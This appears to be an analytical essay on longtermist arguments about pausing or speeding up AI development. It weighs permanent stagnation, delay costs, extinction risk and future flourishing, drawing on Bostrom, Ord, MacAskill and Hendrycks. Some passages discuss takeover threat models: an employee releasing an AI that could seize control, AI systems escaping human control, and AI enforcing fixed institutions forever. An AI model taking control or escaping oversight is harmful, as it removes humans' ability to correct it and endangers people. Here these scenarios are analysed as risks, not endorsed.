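Longtermists who make this argument want people to speed up beneficial uses of AI while building safeguards against harmful ones. They don't usually conclude that developers should race. But the argument for treating stagnation as an existential risk depends on two premises that are much weaker than the rest: that a high-value future requires advanced AI, and that a failure to build it would be permanent.

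### Does a good future need advanced AI?

If technological maturity is the standard, a civilisation that never learns to build advanced AI falls short almost by definition, since AI far more capable than humans is presumably feasible. But this doesn't determine how good its future would be. The civilisation could cure most diseases, end poverty and live in peace for a million years while remaining well short of the greatest possible control over nature. People who think the value of the future lies mainly in the number of happy lives will regard this as a drastic loss, but those who care more about how well each generation lives may see no catastrophe, especially if the society had thought carefully about superintelligence and decided against it.

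There is also a practical case for the premise. Advanced AI could greatly speed up scientific projects that might otherwise take millennia, and it may be needed to govern and supply settlements light years apart. But a few thousand years is short compared with the time humanity could have, so if AI is needed only to make progress faster, going without it causes a delay, not a permanent loss. Supporters of the argument concede that people might prosper without all of these technologies. They claim that without AI a prosperous long-term future becomes so unlikely that it is practically infeasible, but they don't estimate how likely it is with or without AI.

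The strongest practical reason to think AI is necessary is that it might protect humanity from other existential risks. Asteroids are a poor example. An object would probably have to be 3 to 10 kilometres across to cause human extinction, and Bostrom wrote in 2002 that objects of 1 kilometre or more hit the Earth only about once every 500,000 years. He also thought humanity would have a good chance of diverting one with a nuclear-armed rocket if it was detected in time.

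Engineered diseases are a better example, because the tools for making them keep improving. Bostrom now expects existential risk from technologies other than AI to rise, and thinks superintelligence could help people counter bioweapons and avoid wars if it shared human aims. This is a serious reason to want advanced AI at some point, but a weaker reason to want it soon, since AI is itself one of the dangers. In 2002, Bostrom ranked the possible causes of sudden extinction in rough order of probability, and put badly programmed superintelligence just above engineered diseases and well above asteroids.

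Other routes to the same goals may exist. Specialised systems such as AlphaFold already speed up biology without being able to plan or act strategically. Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested genetically engineering a team of exceptionally intelligent people to guide the world through the transition to superintelligence. That proposal has obvious problems, but anyone who claims that only AI could raise humanity's abilities far enough has to explain why no similar approach would work over the next ten thousand years.

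I think the premise is plausible for an interstellar civilisation and doubtful for a future that is merely very good. How much stagnation matters then depends on how much better the interstellar future would be, and people will probably keep disagreeing about that for a long time.

### How a pause could become permanent

Even if a high-value future requires advanced AI, humanity loses that future only if it never builds the AI. Developers are making rapid progress, so the most likely reason for never building it is that people decide to stop. Almost nobody who calls for a pause says it should be permanent, so the dispute is about whether a pause meant to be temporary would end.

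Bostrom lists several ways in which a temporary pause in AI development might become permanent. Governments could introduce a short moratorium to give safety research time to catch up, and the moratorium could become a "de facto permaban." They might also keep extending it without ever declaring it permanent.

One cause of repeated extensions is hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give far more weight to immediate costs than to distant ones. Bostrom's example is a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. A constant discount rate could explain this only if it were something like 50 percent a minute. Similarly, people might sincerely agree to launch superintelligence in ten years, think "not today" when the date arrives, and set a new date that they will also postpone.

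The same thing could happen even if nobody is inconsistent. Suppose the people in charge are always healthy and about 45 years old. They are unlikely to die soon, so it is in their interest to wait twenty years for AI to become safer. Twenty years later they are 65 and would like to go ahead, but a new group of healthy 45-year-olds is in charge, and it is in that group's interest to wait another twenty years. This repeats with each new group, so the launch never happens.

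Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this kind of endless postponement, because someone would go ahead anyway. He is more worried about a single dominant developer, or an international body with broad discretion over timing. If a global agreement is tightly enforced, no rival can end the delay by continuing development. If enforcement is loose, development may continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries, which makes a ban less safe but also less likely to be permanent.

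Bostrom expects a moratorium to be easier to lift if government officials adopt it for practical reasons than if it comes out of a mass movement against AI, which might make the very idea of superintelligence shameful.

A pause could also become permanent because its supporters want it to. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes a family of plans for a global pause that would ideally last decades. Researchers could use the time to work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, or on ways to raise human intelligence. Or governments could "fortify" the pause so that it can last indefinitely. Such a pause may still end, but fortifying it means removing some of the ways it could.

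Another difficulty is that an agreement to stop is easier to design than an agreement to start again. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, calls these "red-lighting" and "green-lighting" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). To approve new systems, an international institution would need to evaluate their safety, which Carlsmith thinks would be hard unless the participating countries shared algorithms and other secrets. If governments agree on red-lighting first and leave green-lighting for later, they may have no procedure for ending the pause, even when most of them want to end it.

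### Whether lost investment would come back

*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a November 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, gives an economic reason to think that AI development would be hard to restart. It starts from the scaling hypothesis, the idea that AI improves mainly because developers use more computing power to train it. On this view, progress comes from growing investment and from Moore's law, the long-running trend for chips to deliver more computing power for the same money. Moore's law drives progress over the long run, while investment drives it over the short run and depends on momentum, the cost of debt and the mood of the markets.

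According to wolajacy, AI progress looks exponential only because spending has grown so fast. Wolajacy adds that investors are easily frightened, citing the recent crisis over Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as a relatively small example. A pause would therefore probably lead to an "AI winter," a long slump in funding, after which only Moore's law would drive AI progress.

This is a good argument that a pause could last longer than planned, but it doesn't show that a pause would be permanent, because Moore's law would continue to make computing power cheaper. Suppose that the largest training runs cost $10 billion when a pause begins, and that afterwards investors will risk only $100 million. If the price of computing power halves every two and a half years, the same training run will cost $100 million after about 17 years. The AI industry now pays for much of the progress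 in chips, so a slump in AI investment might slow Moore's law. But even if prices halved only once a decade, it would take about 66 years. Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and it recovered both times.

Seventeen years would matter enormously to people alive now, and wolajacy's essay is partly about them. wolajacy argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk, because "if no one builds it, everyone dies." If nothing else stops ageing, this is true of each person now alive, but not of humanity, since people who die of old age can leave descendants who could build superintelligence later.

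### The case that people would start again

Katja Grace (2026), who researches the future of AI, argued earlier the same month in *Live disagreements with people around me* that the risk of AI development stopping for an extremely long time is low. Grace compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. If the technology is so wonderful, Grace writes, "you're probably not going to forget about it!" Grace also thinks the worry involves a strange distrust of the future, as if people today had to make the decision because they were so much more capable of acting than their successors.

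Grace finds the opposing view so odd that she says she may be missing something. I think she misses that people can remember a technology and still not use it. People still remember supersonic passenger travel, but no airline has offered it since Concorde retired in 2003. In the example of the 45-year-olds, people may all know what superintelligence could do and still never launch it.

Technologies can lapse for decades, but that is weak evidence that they can lapse forever. If a ban has a 1 percent chance of ending in any given year, it has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century but only about a one in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. Such a ban would deprive most people alive today of any benefit from advanced AI, yet it would be brief in a history that could run for millions of years. A ban becomes permanent only if something reduces the yearly chance of its ending almost to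 zero and keeps it there.

Grace and those who fear a permanent ban therefore disagree partly about which possibilities to consider. Grace's argument works well for an ordinary ban, which some future government will have the motive and the means to end. Bostrom is most concerned about a world in which a single authority could keep the ban in place. If a pause has a 3 percent chance of leading to a regime that can't be dislodged, it carries roughly a 3 percent risk of permanent stagnation, however quickly it would end in the other cases.

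Technical progress makes an unshakeable ban harder to achieve. Carlsmith points out that research on algorithms is much harder to monitor than large collections of chips. As algorithms improve, any chips outside regulators' control become more powerful, which could severely limit how long a pause lasts, especially among countries that don't trust one another. This supports Grace's prediction that development would restart, but it offers little reassurance about safety, because the pause could end with a secret project building superintelligence, which is perhaps the most dangerous way to avoid permanent stagnation.

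### Option value

Grace's complaint about distrusting the future is related to what economists call *option value*, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. If people can launch superintelligence now or later, and will know more later, waiting has an advantage that a comparison between launching now and never launching leaves out. The advantage shrinks if they might lose the choice by waiting.

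Suppose a safe launch would give humanity a future worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and permanent stagnation is worth 10. Launching now has a 20 percent chance of causing extinction, so on average it is worth 80. Suppose also that a ten-year pause would give researchers time to remove the danger, and that losing ten years is negligible in such a long future. If the pause is certain to end, it is worth 100, which is 20 more than launching now.

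Now let *q* be the chance that the pause never ends. The pause's average value is then 100(1 − *q*) + 10*q*, or 100 − 90*q*. This is more than 80 as long as *q* is below about 22 percent, so the pause is worthwhile even if the risk of it becoming permanent is considerable.

The answer depends heavily on what people would learn or fix during the pause. If ten years of research would only reduce the chance of extinction from 20 to 15 percent, the pause is worth 85(1 − *q*) + 10*q*, which beats launching now only if *q* is below about 7 percent. If the research would achieve nothing, any chance that the pause becomes permanent counts against it. The answer also depends on how bad stagnation is. Someone who values a permanently stagnant future at 60 instead of 10 should accept the pause that removes the danger as long as *q* is below 50 percent. Two people who agree about every risk could therefore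 disagree about pausing if only one of them thinks a good future needs advanced AI.

Bostrom models how much the information from safety tests could be worth. A developer has a system that might be capable of causing extinction, and initially thinks the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Researchers make the system safer over time and test it each time they have cut its risk by another fifth. A system's chance of failing a test equals its chance of causing catastrophe.

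The developer's average estimate at the start is 50 percent. If we ignore the improvements between tests, a single pass lowers it to about 20 percent and a single failure raises it to about 80 percent. The best plan is therefore to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Bostrom finds that testing improves the expected outcome, sometimes by shortening the wait and sometimes by lowering the risk at launch. But he adds that the value of testing depends crucially on whether decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. A government that would extend the pause even after a pass, or a company that would launch even after a failure, gains nothing from the test.

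Carlsmith argues for "building the brakes," or developing society's ability to slow AI development if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. Having that ability doesn't commit anyone to using it. Carlsmith notes that the most advanced AI depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which governments could control. Carlsmith also worries that international restraints would concentrate power. This concentration could make a pause hard to end.

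Launching superintelligence is probably the least reversible choice. People can't undo extinction, and even if everyone survives, they may be unable to recall a system far more capable than they are. A pause is easy to reverse at first but gets harder to reverse as engineers take other jobs, investors put their money elsewhere and the agency enforcing the pause develops an interest in its own survival. This is a strong argument for pausing before a dangerous launch, and also for deciding, before the pause begins, how it will end.

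Some proposals are designed to be reversible. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) defends a pause in which one company stops training more capable models and starts again if others don't follow. The company would move its staff to alignment research and existing products, so it would keep most of the people it needed to restart. This partly answers wolajacy, although investors could still lose interest. Irving also concedes that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its pause was influencing others, and companies tend not to act on such evidence.

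Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because the pause ends naturally when a competitor catches up. For a close race between the United States and China, he suggests that both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle.

These pauses are unlikely to become permanent, but they are also short. Bostrom thinks the leading developer is only a few months ahead. If making superintelligence safe takes a few months of work on a finished system, a short pause could provide most of the benefit with little risk of stagnation. If it takes decades, only a tightly enforced global pause is likely to last long enough, and such a pause would be the hardest to end.

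## Delay, extinction and shortfall over the very long run

Humanity could miss the benefits of advanced AI by getting them late, by dying out or stagnating first, or by building the technology and then using it poorly. Anyone who takes the impersonal view, which counts possible future people too, can measure all these losses on one scale. Over a future that might last a billion years, a delay of a few decades would lose almost none of the potential value, while extinction would lose all of it and a permanently mediocre future could lose nearly as much.

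### The lives lost to delay

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, tried to estimate how much is lost through delay. An advanced civilisation could use the energy of stars now burning in empty space to support people with worthwhile lives. Until such a civilisation exists, that energy goes to waste and nobody can recover it.

Bostrom considered the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, which he took to hold about 10^13 stars. With technology that engineers have outlined but not built, a civilisation might use each star to power computers that carry out 10^42 operations a second, or 10^55 across the supercluster. A human brain performs perhaps 10^17 operations a second, so the computers could run 10^55 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38 human minds at once. If each mind lives for about a century, every century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives. A century has about 3 billion seconds,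 so that is roughly 10^29 fewer lives for each second of delay.

The estimate assumes that simulated minds would have experiences like ours. For readers who doubt this, Bostrom gave a lower figure that counts only biological humans. If an average star could support 10 billion people, the supercluster could hold 10^23 at a time, and each second of delay would still prevent more than 10^13 lives, over a thousand times the number of people alive now. He thought the exact numbers mattered much less than their huge size.

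Most of this loss is not a foregone benefit, because nobody in 2003 could have settled the supercluster by 2004. People can only change the date when settlement begins. But if faster research brought that date forward by a single second, it would seem to do more good than almost any charity. This follows from utilitarianism, which aims to maximise total welfare, and from any other view that adds up the value of separate lives and doesn't value a life less because it comes later.

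### Why Bostrom puts safety first

Bostrom concluded that preventing extinction matters more than settling space sooner. People today can change the date of settlement by years or decades at most, which is little compared with the billions of years that galaxies last, whereas extinction would mean losing the whole future.

If a civilisation would last a billion years and produce the same value in each of them, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 percent of the total. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would add the same amount in expectation. Since the future could be longer than a billion years, Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years. He concluded that a utilitarian's first four priorities should all be to reduce existential risk.

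On the same assumptions, a ten-year pause in AI development reduces the future's value by one part in 100 million. The pause is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by more than that tiny fraction. But it is a mistake if its only effect is to raise the chance of permanent stagnation by a similar amount. On the impersonal view, ten years of missed cures and lower incomes matter very little compared with whether the pause makes a permanent loss more or less likely. Someone who opposes a pause for the sake of 10^38 future lives therefore has to argue that it would make such a loss more likely.

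The result depends heavily on how long humanity would last after surviving the present danger. If it continued to face a 1 percent risk of extinction every century, it would survive for only about 10,000 more years on average. Lowering today's risk by one percentage point would then justify a delay of about a hundred years, rather than ten million. That is still longer than any pause under discussion, but a ten-year pause would have to lower the risk by about a tenth of a percentage point to be justified. The astronomical version of the argument assumes that humanity eventually becomes very safe, which some people hope superintelligence would bring about.

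Bostrom also acknowledged that people who care mainly about those already alive should give more weight to speed, because existing people can die of old age before the benefits arrive.

### The future as an area under a curve

A delay shifts the whole future later, but other actions might change how good it is or how quickly it improves. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord offers a way to compare these effects by plotting humanity's value at each moment against time. The total value of the future is the area under the curve, which equals its average height multiplied by its length.

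For a classical utilitarian, the height of the curve is all the happiness at that moment minus all the suffering. Others might include knowledge, art or equality. The method works for any theory on which we can assign value to particular times and add it up, so it excludes, for example, the view that what matters is the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. Ord gives a benefit the same weight whenever it comes. His framework also leaves out rights and unbreakable rules, which may matter more than the total.

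Ord then considers four simple ways to change the curve. An *advancement* moves it to the left, so humanity reaches every stage sooner by the same amount of time. A *speed-up* compresses it so that, for example, what would have taken 101 years takes 100, and what would have taken 1,010 takes 1,000. A *gain* raises the curve by a fixed amount at every moment, and an *enhancement* raises it by a fixed percentage.

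The value of an advancement or speed-up depends partly on whether it also makes humanity end sooner. The table applies Ord's formulas to an invented future that lasts a million years. In this future, humanity produces 1 unit of value a year today and 120 a year when it ends. It averages 100 units a year, for a total of 100 million.

| Change | Ord's formula for the value added | Size of the change | Units added |
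|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement, end date fixed | (final value − current value) × years advanced | 1 year | 119 |
| Advancement, end date moves too | −current value × years advanced | 1 year | −1 |
| Speed-up by a factor *s*, end date fixed | (final value − average value) × (1 − 1/*s*) × length | 1 percent | about 198,000 |
| Speed-up by a factor *s*, end date moves too | −average value × (1 − 1/*s*) × length | 1 percent | about −990,000 |
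| Gain | yearly increase × length | 0.01 units a year | 10,000 |
| Enhancement by a factor *e* | (*e* − 1) × average value × length | 1 percent | 1,000,000 |

An advancement adds little because its effect doesn't grow with the length of the future. If the end date is fixed, humanity skips one year at today's level and gets one more year at the final level. Doubling the length of the future would double the enhancement's value but leave the advancement's at 119 units.

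Lowering a near-term existential risk works like an enhancement, because it multiplies the expected value of the whole future. Raising humanity's chance of survival from 80 to 81 percent multiplies that value by 81/80, an increase of 1.25 percent. Ord finds that if the future lasts a million years, advancing all progress by a year is worth about as much as improving the chance of survival by one part in a million. He thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve, since the advance might take as much effort as everyone alive puts in over a year.

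Speed-ups, gains and enhancements look more impressive in the table, but they are hard to achieve because the improvements must be permanent and must never have happened otherwise. People in at least five parts of the world invented farming independently, so the first farmers probably only made it arrive earlier. The phonetic alphabet arose just once, so it is a better candidate for a real speed-up.

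Many claims about the long-run value of faster AI look overstated under the same test. If a company builds superintelligence two years before a competitor would have built an equally good system, it has achieved a two-year advancement rather than a permanent speed-up of science. Anyone who stops the company has likewise caused a two-year delay. The loss extends over the whole future only if nobody else would ever have built such a system.

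### When progress brings the end closer

Ord develops the point about end dates in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The usual case for progress is that life has tended to get better, so if everything happened a year sooner, people at almost every future date would be better off. Ord objects that humanity's trajectory must end at some point.

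If humanity ends because the Sun burns out or an asteroid hits, the date doesn't depend on progress, and the usual case for advancing progress holds. But if people instead discover an easily obtained technology that soon kills everyone, advancing all progress by a year would bring that discovery forward by a year too. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, which gets the listener to the best songs sooner but means hearing one song fewer.

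*Astronomical Waste* describes a case in which the end date is mostly fixed, because the stars burn down whether or not anyone is using them. With advanced AI, the end date could instead depend on when superintelligence is built. If superintelligence is going to destroy humanity whenever it arrives, building it sooner only loses the years humanity would otherwise have had before then.

Ord describes himself as an advocate of progress who has found a gap in the argument for it. Historians can show that progress has improved people's lives, but this doesn't establish whether progress will also shorten humanity's future. Economists often miss the problem because they assume that progress continues forever, so there are always later gains to bring forward. Others discount future welfare, which can justify advancing progress even if doing so reduces total welfare, but that justification depends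 on impatience.

The objection is less damaging for people who are unsure how humanity will end. In the example above, a one-year advancement gains 119 units if the end date is fixed and loses 1 if it moves. Advancing progress is therefore a good bet if there is more than a 1 in 120 chance that the end date is fixed. The bet gets worse if later years aren't much better than the present.

Progress might also shorten the time humanity spends in danger. Suppose that nuclear war and engineered diseases together carry a one in a thousand chance of extinction each year, and that a safe superintelligence would remove that risk. Getting the superintelligence a year sooner then saves 0.1 percent of the future, or about 100,000 units, far more than the 119 units gained from the advancement itself. Ord would welcome an argument of this kind but doesn't think we can assume it works, because natural extinction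 risks are small and progress seems to have created larger ones. The argument also fails as a case for building superintelligence soon if haste makes the system itself more dangerous by a similar amount.

Another possibility is to advance some fields ahead of others, which Ord calls *differential progress*. Better institutions and defences against dangerous technology could make the future longer or better, rather than just bring it forward. But if advancing everything at once were harmful and advancing these fields were good, advancing only the other fields would be even worse. Ord accepts that this could be a reason to delay some scientific and economic progress. None of this shows that stagnation would be better than progress, so the case against a permanent ban on AI is unaffected.

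### Surviving and flourishing

If humanity survives, the future could still be far worse than it might have been. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, argues in *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) that this may be a larger problem than extinction. He divides the expected value of the future into two factors. *Surviving* is the chance that we avoid a catastrophe this century that leaves the future with almost no value. *Flourishing* is how good the future will be if we do avoid such a catastrophe, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

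MacAskill's illustrative figures, which he says are close to his own views, are 80 percent for Surviving and 10 percent for Flourishing. Multiplying them gives an expected value of 8 percent of the best feasible future. Making survival certain would by itself raise this to 10 percent, a gain of 2 points. Ensuring instead that any surviving civilisation did as well as possible would raise it to 80 percent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

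The ratio depends heavily on the inputs. With Surviving at 95 percent and Flourishing at 5 percent, it is 361. *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, a supplement to the series, also uses 65 percent for Surviving and 50 percent for Flourishing, which lowers the ratio to 1.9. The figure for Flourishing therefore needs to be well justified, and it is much harder to estimate than it looks.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, defines how good a future is by comparing it with a gamble between the best future and extinction. Anyone who says a future is 10 percent as good as the best one must prefer an 11 percent chance of the best future and an 89 percent chance of extinction to having the lesser future for certain. The essay describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live in freedom and peace, with nature restored and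 very little suffering among animals. Most people would probably refuse that gamble if they could have this world for certain. If they are right to refuse, this world is more than 10 percent as good as the best future.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think our intuitions mislead us here. Even the common-sense utopia might be tiny compared with a civilisation spread over many galaxies. It might treat digital minds as property, or fill the world with lives that are pleasant but lack what makes a life most worth living. People could make any of these mistakes contentedly, without noticing. Moorhouse adds, in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* from April 2026, that a very low-scoring future could still be far better than the world today, and its joys would be just as real.

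### Multiplying the factors

*No Easy Eutopia* suggests that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety, so that a very low score on any one of them would remove most of the value. In a toy model with five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48, so the average future is about 7 percent as good.

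This model's result depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably also be better than average at sharing power and protecting freedom. If all five factors always took the same value, the average product would be about 0.17, more than five times the average under independence. That would still be a large shortfall, but we can't tell from the model whether the true figure is nearer 7 percent or 17 percent, or whether five is the right number of factors.

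The critics' more serious objection is that a product of numbers between 0 and 1 can never be negative, yet the future could be worse than extinction. People might spread suffering wild animals to other planets, or run vast numbers of digital minds in misery. A reader in the discussion with Moorhouse doubted that we should expect the future to be good on balance, given how different our descendants may be from us. Moorhouse replied that the series left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they were unlikely or unimportant. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) explicitly assumes that Flourishing is positive, since otherwise helping humanity to survive would make things worse.

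Negative futures change the arithmetic. Suppose nine out of ten surviving futures are worth 10 percent of the best one, and the tenth is worth minus 50 percent. Flourishing then averages 4 percent, and making survival certain adds only 0.8 points instead of 2. Replacing the terrible futures with empty ones would add 4 points, five times as much. The criticism supports MacAskill's claim that quality matters as well as survival, but it suggests that preventing terrible futures could be more urgent than perfecting good ones. It is also a reason to be wary of anything that merely makes humanity more powerful.

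### Whether anyone can improve the far future

MacAskill considers tractability, or how much difference people can make by working on a problem, the strongest objection to his view. For this reason, he says only that Flourishing is "in the same ballpark of priority" as Surviving. If a given amount of work closes 1 percent of the gap in survival but only one thirty-sixth of 1 percent of the gap in flourishing, then working on flourishing does no more good, even though it is the larger problem.

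The supplement gives several reasons to worry about this. Campaigners against extinction can appeal to most people's strong desire not to die. US government agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the risk that everyone in the country dies. Few people care nearly as much about how distant galaxies are used, and some may oppose rights for digital minds because those rights would cost them money.

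Individual organisations can also do more to improve the odds of survival than to promote flourishing. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, and a company can fund alignment research, but rules for settling space need agreement between governments. Some questions about flourishing may arise only after AI has become extremely capable, when AI systems could study them better than we can. The field of AI safety took many years to build, so a new field devoted to flourishing might arrive too late.

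In his supplement, however, MacAskill points out that people who save the world from catastrophe may tend to save worse worlds. For example, the world might be equally likely to be well run, with a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and Flourishing at 19 percent, or badly run, with a 38 percent risk and Flourishing at 1 percent. These average to the original figures of 20 percent risk and 10 percent Flourishing. But if you learn that a catastrophe would have happened without your help, there is a 95 percent chance that you are in the badly run world, and Flourishing in the future you saved averages only 1.9 percent. The argument is clever, but it depends on a link between risk and bad government that nobody has measured. A well-run world might also face a high risk because AI is hard to control.

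### Why faster AI would not close the gap

The shortfall MacAskill describes comes mainly from people's values and institutions, which more powerful technology doesn't automatically improve. Slavery and the subjection of women persisted because of what people believed, not because societies were too poor to end them. Incomes have risen enormously over the past few centuries, yet humans now keep tens of billions of farm animals a year in miserable conditions. *No Easy Eutopia* suggests that this suffering may cancel out most or all of the improvement in human welfare. Whether or not that is right, wealth plainly let people do more of what they already wanted, including things that were wrong.

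Advanced AI could cure diseases and make everyone rich while leaving open who controls the new resources, how they treat digital minds and whether they can change course later. In Ord's terms, getting the technology sooner is an advancement, and permanently improving the values that guide its use is an enhancement. Over a billion years, a society that would use superintelligence badly gains very little from getting it in 2030 instead of 2040.

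Faster AI could make the shortfall worse. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes two ways AI might make this century's arrangements permanent. AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because they can copy themselves exactly and compare each copy with the original to check that its goals haven't changed. Once groups have settled different star systems, the distances between them may also make each one so easy to defend that the first division of space lasts forever. If people are about to make their institutions permanent, they have good reason to spend longer thinking about them, and the paper lists delaying advanced AI as one way to get that time.

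There is also an argument against pausing early. In the April discussion, one participant argued for pausing AI as soon as possible, since many chances to improve the future will come early in the transition and people aren't ready to take them. Moorhouse tentatively preferred an international pause two years later, when AI might be able to help with the philosophical and political work. He thought this could make the pause ten times more useful. But he also supported efforts to make a pause more likely, and worried that arguing over the exact date could prevent one. AI could therefore help close the gap, provided people use it to do so before they make irreversible decisions.

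The shortfall also complicates Bostrom's advice to minimise existential risk. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines that terrorists could soon use bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would eliminate a 1 percent risk of extinction this century, but it would also make society permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, reducing the value of the future by 5 percent. On average, the future is worth 99 percent of its potential without the government and 95 percent with it. Anyone minimising only existential risk would still choose the government, because a 5 percent loss isn't large enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

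Bostrom has a possible answer. He wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, and suggested that many civilisations that are good enough would gradually approach the best path. A 5 percent loss would then tend to correct itself. That may be true of a free society that keeps learning, but it is hard to believe of one in which an immortal dictator, or an AI enforcing a constitution, can stop anyone from changing the rules. A tightly enforced ban on AI has the same problem if it needs a government that nobody can remove, because that government may do lasting damage even if the ban ends. The total value of the future could also fall anywhere between very good and very bad, since different groups might control different regions of space, and some might use them well and others badly.

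### Counting possible minds

Nearly all the lives in Bostrom's larger estimate belong to simulated minds. The supercluster could support 10^38 of them at a time, a quadrillion times the 10^23 biological humans it could support. Someone who simply maximised the expected number of good lives would prefer a one in a trillion chance of the simulated civilisation, with extinction otherwise, to a guarantee that biological humans would settle every star in the supercluster.

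Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026) that total utilitarianism, which aims to maximise the sum of wellbeing whoever has it, endangers humanity. If AIs could get far more happiness than humans from the same electricity, the theory implies that they should have all of it. Philosophers call such a being a *utility monster*, and used to treat it as a fantasy that showed what was wrong with utilitarianism. Hendrycks worries that AI companies may build one.

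Hendrycks worries that utilitarians at these companies might accept a risk of human extinction, though he doesn't claim that they want it. For example, if voters decided to limit the power of AI and keep people in charge, an employee might think this would sacrifice an immense amount of future happiness. That employee might be tempted to release an AI that could take control, even with no guarantee that humans would survive. Hendrycks cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. The estimate is one person's guess, and it doesn't cover how many of them would act on the belief.

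The usual definition of existential risk refers to Earth-originating intelligent life, which could include AIs. Hendrycks recalls that Bostrom's former institute at Oxford sometimes distinguished "x-risk", the threat to all such life, from "hx-risk", the threat to humans. If happy AIs replaced humanity, the loss might be negligible under the broader definition. Bostrom's argument for safety over speed therefore supports protecting humans only if humans matter in their own right or AI successors would probably do worse.

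In an online discussion of the essay, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, one reply was that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes where it leads, but slave owners would also have disliked being told to free their slaves. This is a fair point about method, although ending slavery required people to stop harming others, while replacement by AI would require them to die. Another reply was that utilitarians have good reasons to keep humans alive, since AIs may feel nothing, or may suffer. A system that escapes human control would probably pursue some arbitrary goal rather than anyone's happiness.

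Hendrycks's own proposal, Eigenism, gives more weight to people the more closely connected we are to them. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* objects that if many copies of a suffering person already exist, the theory implies that creating a huge number more is hardly bad. Putting an upper limit on the value of a population doesn't work much better. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that the value of helping people today would then depend on how well ancient societies or distant aliens have lived. Badness also doesn't seem to have a limit, since ten times as many people in agony seems about ten times as bad. Limiting only goodness looks odd, and it could mean that even a tiny chance of a universe full of suffering makes extinction preferable to survival.

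The best reply to Hendrycks separates how good an outcome would be from what people may do to bring it about. Someone can believe that 10^38 happy minds would be wonderful and still hold that nobody may gamble with eight billion lives to create them. Neither Ord nor MacAskill claims that we should always maximise value by any means. But this distinction doesn't fully protect human interests. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Bostrom note that even if nobody's rights are violated, digital minds with greater needs could have stronger claims to scarce resources, leaving less for humans. According to Hendrycks, they discuss a compromise that gives such minds 99.99 percent of resources and humans 0.01 percent. He likens the human share to a terrarium. In Bostrom's supercluster, that share would be about a billion stars, so the real worry is whether humans could ensure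 that they kept it.

People who reject the idea of digital welfare can still compare delay with extinction, because the number of minds cancels out. If 8 billion humans lived on Earth for a billion years, about as long as it will stay habitable, ten million years of delay would again be as bad as adding one percentage point of extinction risk. Rejecting digital welfare could change their estimate of the shortfall much more. If simulated minds don't count and a larger population isn't better, the common-sense utopia may be close to the best future available, and MacAskill's figure of 10 percent would be far too low.

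## The cost of delay for people alive today

A ten-year delay is a quarter of the time the average person alive today has left, though it is almost nothing beside a future of a billion years. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom put safety ahead of speed for the sake of future people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, published in February 2026, he works out when a launch would be best for people who already exist, counting only how long and how well they live.

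Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient will probably die within months. The operation might kill the patient, but if it works it adds many years of better health. The patient could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, but might die first. Bostrom thinks this analogy fits better than the one writers who fear AI have used, Russian roulette, which a healthy person has no reason to play.

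About 170,000 people already die every day from all causes. Yudkowsky and Soares titled their book against superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replied that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, a point wolajacy later repeated.

### Launching now or never

In the simplest model, people either launch superintelligence today or never do. If they never do, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately. If it succeeds, medicine lowers everyone's annual chance of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. At that constant rate, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

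If the chance of failure is *x*, launching gives each person an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. For example, if *x* is 96 percent, the average is 56 years, so by this measure launching is better than a certain 40 years.
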